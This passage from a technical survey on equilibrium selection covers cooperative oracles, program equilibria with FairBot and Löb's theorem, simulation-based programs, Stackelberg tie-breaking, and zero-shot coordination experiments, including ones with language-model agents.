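A Pareto condition narrows the choice to one outcome only if the players agree on what is best. Suppose Ann would rather see a film and Bob would rather play a board game, but both would rather be together than alone. Seeing the film together and playing the board game together are both Pareto-optimal, and different cooperative oracles select different outcomes.

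Dividing money raises the same difficulty. In the ultimatum game over \$100, a responder who considers an even split fair could reject an offer of *x* dollars below 50 with probability (50 − *x*)/(100 − *x*). The proposer then averages \$50 from any such offer, the same as from an even split. If the proposer thinks 60/40 is fair and offers \$40, the responder refuses one time in six, so the proposer averages \$50 and the responder \$33.33. This policy resists exploitation and tolerates some disagreement about fairness, but the programmer has to specify which split is fair.

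The definition of dependence is also crude. One program counts as depending on another whenever it queries the oracle about it, even if the answer has no effect. An idle query about the jailer in one prisoner's code would make that prisoner depend on the jailer. If mutual cooperation left the jailer worse off, the oracle could then just as well select mutual defection. A definition based on what programs compute would avoid this, but nobody has found a satisfactory one.

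A more technical obstacle is that the fixed points among the players' strategies may not all correspond to actual oracles. Diffractor could prove this correspondence only for players whose probabilities vary continuously with those of the others. An exact best response in Matching Pennies doesn't vary continuously, because it jumps between heads and tails when the other player's probability of playing heads crosses 1/2. At the crossing point any mixture is acceptable, and the oracle can randomize there, which might supply all of these mixtures.

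That hope fails because Kakutani's theorem requires the set of possible responses to be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Suppose Ann flips a fair coin and Bob asks the oracle whether she is more likely than not to output 1. If the answer is no, he makes move 3. If it is yes, he repeats the query, then makes move 1 on a second yes and move 2 on a no. An oracle that always answers yes gives the three moves probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. One that answers yes half the time gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. No oracle produces the average of these, which is 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4, because an oracle that gives move 1 a probability of 5/8 must answer yes about 79 percent of the time, and move 3 then has a probability of about 0.21 instead of 0.25.

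An earlier proposal put the Pareto condition into the players' code, which creates other problems. Its programs shift their probabilities slightly whenever a small joint shift would benefit both players. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt it can leave both players hunting hare. If both hunt stag with probability *s*, each averages $4s^2 + 3(1 - s)$, which falls from 3 to about 2.44 as *s* rises from 0 to 3/8, and returns to 3 only at *s* = 3/4. Small steps away from hare therefore make both players worse off, even though each would average 4 at *s* = 1.

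*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal outcome by elimination. It divides the possible combinations of mixed strategies into small cells, and each player ranks the cells by their utility at the cell's centre, breaking ties in favour of Pareto improvements. In each round, the players adjust their strategies so that no fixed point can fall in their lowest-ranked remaining cells. The centre of the last remaining cell must be Pareto-optimal among the cell centres, because every player would have ranked a Pareto improvement higher and eliminated it later.

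A commenter found a flaw in using cell centres. Suppose the surviving centre gives three players 2, 2 and 3, while another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The second is not a Pareto improvement, because the third player gets slightly less, but a nearby point might give 100, 100 and 3. Making the cells smaller doesn't reliably help. The post's author responded by settling for a weaker goal, an outcome that no alternative improves on by more than a small margin for everyone.

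### Evidential equilibria and the path to a limit

The May 2015 workshop that tried adding noise to oracle calls also considered changing how players evaluate their actions. An evidential player judges an action by the average payoff conditional on taking it, and so treats the choice as evidence about what the other player does. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma ends in mutual cooperation with probability 1 − *ε* and in mutual defection with probability *ε*. The expected payoff is then 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better. In the limit as *ε* shrinks to zero, both players cooperate with certainty. The workshop called such a limit an evidential equilibrium. Before the limit is taken, *ε* must be positive because a conditional payoff is undefined for an action that never occurs.

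The result depends on how the limit is approached. Suppose instead that both players almost always defect, with a tiny probability of each outcome in which exactly one of them cooperates. A player who cooperates then learns that the other is defecting and expects 0, so defecting is better, and in the limit both defect. Every Nash equilibrium is also an evidential equilibrium, because its players act independently and their choices carry no evidence about each other. The new concept therefore adds mutual cooperation without removing mutual defection, and the modeller chooses between them by deciding which rare outcomes to include. After a reader argued that the definition reduced to a much simpler property, it was conceded to be probably wrong, and the replacement offered in reply was soon doubted as well.

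### Program equilibrium and its folk theorem

An older line of work uses programs that read each other instead of an oracle. Each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action or a mixed strategy. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. If only one does, that program defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

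Tennenholtz extended the idea to a folk theorem for one-shot games. Let

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

be the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player *i*, using independent mixed strategies $s_{-i}$, when *i* responds as well as possible. A combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some independent mixed strategies produce it and it gives every player *i* at least $v_i$. In the proof, everyone submits one long program that contains a target strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the programs match, each plays its target. If one differs, the rest hold its owner to $v_i$.

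The target can favor one player. If the common program has Ann cooperate with probability 2/3 and Bob always cooperate, it sustains the same uneven bargain that the repeated game allowed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because two players can submit programs that ignore their input and defect. Reading code makes cooperation possible, but someone still has to choose the target and get the other players to submit exactly the same program.

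That requires prior agreement. In episode 49 of AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld noted that an extra space would break the equilibrium, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". He added that researchers in this field look for equilibria that are good for the players and robust to such details, but that they usually treat robustness informally. Researchers therefore do part of the selection when they decide which programs are worth studying.

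### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for proofs about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

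The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. The result depends on Löb's theorem. Write □*φ* for the arithmetical statement that *φ* has a proof. The theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic proves □*φ* → *φ*, it also proves *φ*. The axioms therefore prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements they prove anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that if *φ* is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

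Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof runs as follows:

1. By the definition of FairBot, the axioms prove □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
2. Together these give (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each part, so □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
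5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot therefore finds its proof, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence *S*, equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *φ*". If the axioms proved *S*, they would also prove that *S* is provable, and therefore prove *φ*. This reasoning can be carried out within the axioms, so they prove □*S* → □*φ*. If they also prove □*φ* → *φ*, they prove □*S* → *φ*, which is equivalent to *S*. Since the axioms now prove *S*, they also prove □*S*, and *φ* follows.

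A real program can't search all possible proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives each FairBot a maximum proof length. Two FairBots find the proof and cooperate if the limit is large enough, but defect if it is too small for any proof.

### Why proof search gives a single answer

For the matching players, one player's probability depends directly on the other's. In a yes-or-no version, *A* would be true exactly when *B* is true, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would satisfy that condition. For FairBots, *A* is true exactly when *B* is provable. The axioms and rules of inference determine what is provable, whereas an oracle may answer either way at its threshold.

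Barasz and colleagues' framework makes this precise with a uniqueness theorem from provability logic. If a condition on a statement *p* mentions *p* only inside □ ("it is provable that"), then any two statements that provably satisfy the condition are provably equivalent. Every statement satisfies *p* ↔ *p*, but only provable statements provably satisfy *p* ↔ □*p*. There is a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which rules out mutual defection, even though that outcome looks consistent before one checks for the proof.

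The uniqueness theorem doesn't explain why the single answer is cooperation. According to Barasz and colleagues, the symmetry breaks because FairBot needs a positive reason to cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a FairBot with a limited proof length, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD with a long enough limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC. The Löbian argument is the same with the actions exchanged, so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect.

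Duclaux and colleagues turned this symmetry into a general theorem and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs swaps the actions they play. The programs contain no payoffs, so a higher payoff for cooperation can't affect which action the logic selects. The theorem also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same proof limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Each program is the other with the actions swapped, so they must act differently. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it defects while CUPOD cooperates.

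A designer still has a good reason to prefer DUPOC, because CUPOD can be exploited. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects doesn't fit. The same reasoning helps in the Stag Hunt. A program that hunts hare unless it proves that the other will hunt stag never hunts stag alone, and two such programs with enough room for the proof hunt stag together. In these two games, a cautious default action leads to the better equilibrium.

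### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability *ε* it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but sooner or later one cooperates without simulating, and each program before it in the chain copies that action. Oesterheld compared the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

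The effect on the continuum of fixed points is easy to calculate. Two of these programs must satisfy

$$p = \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)q, \qquad q = \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)p.$$

If *ε* is zero, this reduces to *p* = *q*, as for the matching players, and the simulations never end. For any positive *ε*, the only solution is *p* = *q* = 1. This holds even if only one of the two programs has a positive *ε*. But *ε* must not be too large, because a player who always defects against the program averages 1 + 2*ε*, which exceeds 2 if *ε* is above one half.

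The action in the first line determines the outcome. If both programs defect outright with probability *ε* and copy otherwise, the only solution is *p* = *q* = 0. If Ann's program cooperates outright with probability *ε* and Bob's defects outright with probability *δ*, Ann cooperates with probability

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \delta - \varepsilon\delta}.$$

When both probabilities are 1 percent, she cooperates about half the time. If Bob's falls to 0.01 percent, she cooperates about 99 percent of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities affects how often she cooperates, however small they both are.

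More elaborate simulation programs bring back the full range of equilibria. When Oesterheld's original method is used with three players, each program simulates two others, and the simulations may never all finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *ε*, and treats the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the programs with the first few numbers removed, which places them at earlier positions, and responds to the history it observes. By a folk theorem like the one for real repeated games, suitable policies can sustain any payoffs that some joint distribution over actions produces, provided each player gets strictly more than $v_i$. The policy that the programmers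 write into the simulation method therefore determines which of these payoffs result.

Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of three pirates who each get 10 pieces of gold if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, but the other two can hold him to 9 by hiring lawyers. One pirate's program could use a number far along its random sequence to defect with probability 3/4. All the simulations that another program runs on one occasion use the same number, so with probability 1/4 they all show cooperation. The pirate's actual move uses an independently drawn number, so he often escapes punishment. He averages at least 10.65 pieces by the paper's calculation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

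### How much the programmers still have to share

Proof-based and simulation-based programs need much less prior agreement than copy-checkers. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The copy-checker cooperates with neither program. Two FairBots can cooperate while using different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove every theorem of some common system strong enough for the argument.

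FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld's simulating program defects in that test only with probability 1 − *ε*, so he gave PrudentBot an adjustable threshold for how likely the defection must be. If *ε* is 5 percent and the threshold is 99 percent, PrudentBot defects, and the simulating program cooperates only 5 percent of the time.

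Programs in actual tournaments have been less sophisticated. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing code was so fragile in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, and that a later tournament supplied simulation as a built-in tool. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled that programs in one early tournament checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thought the winner had included the words and defected anyway. Language models can now write the programs, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that the models develop code-parsing methods that adapt to their opponents.

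Cooperation also depends on how much information the programs receive about each other. Duclaux and colleagues considered programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. If each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

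Even full transparency and unlimited proof search don't help players choose between equally reasonable targets. Barasz and colleagues listed games with several attractive equilibria as an open problem, noting that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game but don't resolve it. In the example of Ann and Bob's evening out, suppose Ann's program sends her to the film unless it proves that Bob will play the board game, and Bob's program sends him to the board game unless it proves that Ann will go to the film. With the actions relabelled, these programs are DUPOC and CUPOD, so by Duclaux and colleagues' theorem Ann ends up alone at the film and Bob alone at the board game, however long both programs search.

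## Tie-breaking between equally good actions

Maximizing expected payoff determines an agent's action only if one action is best. When two actions tie, the model needs another rule to choose between them. The agent's expected payoff is the same either way, but the other players' payoffs often differ, so the tie-breaking rule can decide the result for them.

### Indifference in mixed equilibria

In any mixed equilibrium, including the Stag Hunt's, players are indifferent between the actions they mix, so their own payoffs don't determine the probability of each action. In a two-player game, the other player's payoffs determine those probabilities.

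Suppose a sponsor changes Matching Pennies by adding two dollars to Ann's winnings when both players choose heads. She now wins $3 for matching on heads and $1 for matching on tails, and still loses $1 for a mismatch. In equilibrium, Ann still plays heads half the time despite the bonus, because those odds keep Bob indifferent and his payoffs haven't changed. Bob's probability of playing heads, *q*, changes instead. Ann averages 3*q* − (1 − *q*) from heads and (1 − *q*) − *q* from tails, and these are equal at *q* = 1/3. But Bob has no reason of his own to choose 1/3, since he expects the same payoff from any odds while Ann randomizes evenly.

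A reflective oracle supplies these odds through its random answers at the threshold. Another approach treats the probabilities as beliefs, like the conjectures in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem. Bob then doesn't need to randomize, and 1/3 is just Ann's estimate of how likely he is to play heads. This explains what 1/3 means but doesn't predict Bob's actual move.

A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first action on the list, rules out mixed equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who each put the chance that the other will hunt stag at exactly 3/4 are indifferent between stag and hare. Both will hunt stag if they break ties towards stag, and both will hunt hare if they break ties towards hare.

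### A leader and an indifferent follower

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and responds as well as possible. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn. When the follower has several best responses, it takes the one best for the leader in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the one worst for the leader in a weak one.

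Let Ann lead and Bob follow in this game, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If they moved at the same time, Ann would play Up, which pays her more whatever Bob does. Bob would play Left, and she would get 2. If she instead commits to playing Down with probability *d*, Bob averages 1 − *d* from Left and *d* from Right. He goes Right if *d* is above 1/2, in which case Ann averages 4 − *d*, so she wants the lowest *d* at which he still goes Right. At exactly 1/2 Bob is indifferent, and Ann gets 3.5 if he goes Right but only 1.5 if he goes Left.

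The strong equilibrium assumes that Bob goes Right. If Ann doubts this, she can play Down with probability *d* = 0.51, which makes Right strictly better for Bob and gives her 3.49. The favourable assumption therefore overstates what she can guarantee only slightly, and it ensures that an equilibrium exists. This game has no weak equilibrium, because Ann can always gain a little by moving *d* closer to 1/2, but her payoff drops sharply at 1/2 itself. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves the same point with a two-by-two game in which a pessimistic leader can get as close as she likes to 1/2 but never reach it. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives the fact that a weak equilibrium may not exist as the main reason security researchers adopted the strong version as their standard.

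In the next game, Bob gets 1 whatever happens. Ann gets 2 if he goes Left and 0 if he goes Right, whatever she does. She can't influence him by committing to an action, because her actions don't affect his payoff. Her value is 2 in the strong equilibrium and 0 in the weak one. A solver that uses the strong convention will return 2, although nothing about the players justifies choosing 2 over 0 or any value in between.

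Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir (2010) showed that games like this one are exceptional. According to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), they proved that the leader's highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs are equal in generic games, meaning roughly those without exact coincidences among the payoffs. In such games the leader can secure almost the full optimistic value by adjusting her commitment slightly, even if the follower doesn't break ties in her favour. The game in which Bob always gets 1 is not generic. If Left gave him 1.01 instead, Ann would get 2 under either convention, and if Right did, she would get 0.

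The theorem justifies the strong convention when payoffs have no special structure. But modellers often choose payoffs for simplicity, and a follower whose utility function omits something the leader cares about is exactly indifferent to it. Constraints on the leader can also prevent the small adjustment from breaking the follower's tie.

Guo and colleagues found this in security games, where a defender commits to random patrols and an attacker then picks a target. They note that ties are routine in these games because efficient algorithms spread protection until several targets are equally attractive to the attacker. In their example, one patrol protects four targets. If the defender can send it to any single target, she covers the second target with probability 1/5 and each of the other three with probability 4/15. All four are then equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender prefers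 that he attack the second. She can get him to do so by covering it slightly less and the others slightly more.

The difficulty arises when the patrol must follow one of four fixed routes. In the strong equilibrium, the defender uses three routes with probability 1/3 each, the attacker chooses the second target, and her payoff is −1/3. But no small change to these probabilities makes the second target his only best choice. If she uses the first route less, he prefers the first target, and any other small change leads him to the third or fourth. She can secure only about −2/3 if she stays near this strategy. She can secure about −1/2 by using the first and fourth routes half the time each, with a slight adjustment. A defender who relies on the convention will therefore expect too high a payoff and choose the wrong patrol.

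Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some commitment makes it the attacker's only best response. The leader can then break any tie in that target's favour by mixing a little of that commitment into her plan. They propose a solution concept based on what the leader can induce, and show that the strong equilibrium's guaranteed value can be arbitrarily worse than that of their concept. Their concern was practical, since software that scheduled security at Los Angeles airport and for the US Federal Air Marshal Service drew on the strong equilibrium.

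Unfavourable tie-breaking does not always reduce the value a leader can secure. In the experiments of *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), where follower payoffs lay between −1 and 1, solutions built to withstand such tie-breaking kept all of the leader's optimistic value, to two decimal places, with a safety margin of up to 0.001. They kept 97 or 98 percent with a margin of 0.01, and between 61 and 79 percent with a margin of 0.1.

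*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) builds such a margin into the solution concept. The follower may take any action that falls short of the best by no more than a set amount, and the leader plans for whichever of these is worst for the leader. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the first game above, Ann must raise *d* just past 0.55 to ensure that Bob goes Right. She then gets just under 3.45, about 0.05 less than in the strong equilibrium, but she no longer relies on Bob to break ties in her favor.

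### Contracts, and followers who must coordinate

Contract theory, which studies how a principal should pay an agent whose effort she can't observe, uses the same convention. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) calls tie-breaking in the principal's favour the "canonical" rule. Suppose effort costs the agent 3 and always produces a result worth 10, while idleness produces nothing. If the principal pays 3 for the result, the agent is indifferent between working and idling. Under the rule he works, and she keeps 7. Paying 3.01 would remove the tie and leave her 6.99. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) compares the best and worst tie-breaking for a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions, and concludes that the rule doesn't matter in the general case.

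The convention is harder to defend with several agents. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) calls it "unreasonable" in that setting and instead has the contract recommend an action to each agent. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower might choose the action the leader prefers, but rejects the assumption that a group of followers will settle on the equilibrium she prefers, because that equilibrium may be bad for all of them.

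A landowner who sets the terms of the Stag Hunt might want to keep her stags. If the strong convention were extended to the two hunters, both would take hares, even though both would do better with a stag. Neither hunter is indifferent, because each strictly prefers to do what the other does. The extended convention is therefore an assumption about which equilibrium two separate players will reach, rather than about ties, and the landowner's wishes give the hunters no reason to reach the one she prefers.

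### The lever game

Agents trained separately face a tie of this kind when they first meet. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that can cooperate with partners they have not communicated or practised with beforehand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game where two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The developers can agree in advance on a training method but have no shared names for the levers.

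The usual method is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. The agent and its copies quickly settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, and they receive it every time. But an agent from another training run has probably settled on a different lever. Only about one in nine pairs of agents from separate runs match, so the average reward across these pairs is about 0.11. Researchers detect this failure with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

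Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, trains an agent to do well with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled. The shuffling is limited to symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. If *J* is the average payoff of a pair of strategies, other-play maximizes

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' strategies and *φ* is a symmetry drawn at random. Any of the nine equal levers can become any other when the labels are shuffled, but the 0.9 lever always stays where it is. If the agents pull it with probability *r*, the objective is $0.9r^2 + (1-r)^2/9$, which is highest at *r* = 1. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, and so does every other agent trained in this way.

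The same calculation shows that other-play would choose the odd lever as long as it paid more than 1/9. Self-play would never choose it, and a cooperative oracle would rule it out, because both players would get more by choosing the same lever from the other nine. But the oracle can require a lever that pays 1 because it also picks which one. Separate agents have nothing to make that choice for them, so the equilibrium with the lowest payoff is the best they can reliably reach.

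Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, so they used these swaps as the symmetries. Agents trained by one self-play method scored 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding both other-play and an extra training task raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

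### Ties that other-play leaves unbroken

Hu and colleagues argued informally that other-play is the best method that developers without shared labels could agree on. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues found that this argument assumes other-play has only one optimal policy (a complete strategy for the agents). To study cases with more than one, they defined the label-free coordination game. Each developer trains a team on a copy of the same problem with randomly changed labels. One agent from each team then joins the others for a single test.

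Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they match and -1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. With no shared labels, they can only choose at random in the first round, for an average score of 0. If they match, they can use that success to coordinate again, either by both repeating the lever they just pulled or by both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

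If two agents both repeat their choice after a successful first round, they average 0.5 over the two rounds, because half the time they match at first and then earn another point. Two agents that both switch after a success also average 0.5, and both policies are optimal under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match after a successful first round, so the pair averages −0.5. If training produces the two policies equally often, cross-play averages 0, and the agents gain nothing from being able to learn from the first round. The ambiguity disappears with ten levers, because "switch" no longer identifies a single lever.

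Treutlein and colleagues suggested that the same problem might partly explain why the basic version of other-play scores more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. They fixed the problem by adding a rule that ranks the optimal policies. A developer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest rank. To make the ranking independent of labels, their program rewrites each history of play in a standard form, and a neural network with fixed random weights assigns it a number. A policy's rank is the average of these numbers over the histories it produces.

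"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" proves that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal in the label-free game. In the paper's experiments, choosing among up to 32 trained policies brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum, both in the two-lever game and in a three-lever game where the players have different roles.

Treutlein and colleagues then argued against their own solution, because developers who can agree on a randomly generated ranking have agreed on an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without one. Some rankings are easier to justify, such as a preference for simple policies, which would favour repeating a successful choice over switching away from it. But in the three-lever game, every policy that is optimal under other-play assigns one of the players to change levers after a failed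 first round. The choice of player seems arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it would be more sensible for both to randomize. No ranking of the optimal policies can select that behaviour, because none of those policies includes it.

They proposed that developers be allowed to share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledged that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. It still has to be drawn somewhere, because it determines whether a tie-breaking rule counts as reasoning or as prior agreement.

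### Zero-shot coordination in 2025 and 2026

Some details on the wrong side of that line turn out to be harmless. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, using 22 versions of the training code that differed in things like network design and how the learning rate changed. Eleven versions produced competent agents. These agents averaged 4.89 in cross-play with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions, so the differences in code had no meaningful effect. However, one team wrote all the versions, and independent teams might also interpret the method itself differently.

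High cross-play scores can also mislead. In 2025, Johannes Forkel and colleagues found that strongly rewarding agents for keeping their choices random during training can stop them from breaking symmetries arbitrarily. In Hanabi this nearly closes the gap between self-play and cross-play. But Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, also paired such agents with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. Their average scores include:

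| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Training with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |

The extra randomness lets separately trained agents play together almost perfectly, but it barely helps them play with the bot. The training method consistently selects one equilibrium, and the bot plays a different one.

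Language models read a description of the game in words, which gives them another possible way to break ties. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game about a cat and a dog. One player sees which animal is present, and the other has to guess. The first player can signal by turning a light on or off, which doesn't affect the payoff. The pair gets 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead show the animal directly, which reduces the payoff by 5 but guarantees a total of 5. Signalling with the light is better than this only if the other player is more than 75 percent likely to read it as intended.

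Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog. When models wrote programs for the game, many listed cat before dog and on before off, and so paired the cat with on. Others read off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with off. Alphabetical order would also fail if one agent had a German description, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse, because it then paid to show the animal about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent, even though its copies had no consistent convention to rely on.

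Agents may also have to choose between a verbal cue and a higher payoff. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow marked another. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs. Either rule breaks the tie, but agents that use different rules still fail to coordinate. The study of focal points covers why labels stand out.

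As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short text on coordination, which told them, among other things, to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. The text resembles the high-level agreement Treutlein and colleagues had in mind. It made agents pay to show the animal in the cat and dog game, and among agents that chose each move directly, it reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. The text could also make agents too cautious. In games where they could have established a convention as they went along, they kept taking the safe option.

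Newer models do much better when they can test and revise their programs. Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. Each run started afresh with a differently worded prompt. In one form of Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's policies averaged 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 6.6 and 4.8 for other-play. The frontier models also had the best cross-play scores on all six layouts of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. Policies written by different companies' models also worked well together, especially those written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

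These policies still have to break ties, and the models may do it in similar ways because they learned from similar material. Chirra and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked layouts, and the models' policies stayed compatible on two new layouts the researchers designed, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. The models could still share a sense of which choice is natural, which Chirra and colleagues compare to the common understanding that people draw on when they coordinate with strangers.

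## Solution concepts and solvers that pick an equilibrium

A program that computes an equilibrium has to return one even if the game has several, so it contains a selection function that assigns a single equilibrium to each game. Greenwald (2005), in *Multiagent Learning in Games*, makes this function explicit by listing a "selection mechanism" among the inputs of a general learning algorithm, next to the discount factor, but it is easy to overlook in other algorithms.

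### Nash-Q and "the" Nash payoff

In a stochastic game, the players move through a series of states and play a small game, called the stage game, in each one. Their actions determine their immediate payoffs and the next state. A single agent can learn to act in such a world by Q-learning, in which it keeps an estimate of the total future payoff from each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the next state, which is the estimate for the best action there.

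With several players, an action has no value of its own, because the result also depends on what the others do. The method of Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, therefore estimates a payoff $Q_i(s,a)$ for every player *i* and every joint action *a* in state *s*. It treats these estimates as the payoffs of a stage game and values the next state *s′* by a Nash equilibrium of that game:

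$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_i(Q_1(s'),\dots,Q_n(s'))\big].$$

Here *α* is the learning rate, $r_i$ the immediate payoff and *γ* the discount factor. The term $\mathrm{Nash}_i$ contains the selection function. In their survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) call the term an abuse of notation because it stands for "the" Nash payoff in games that may have many.

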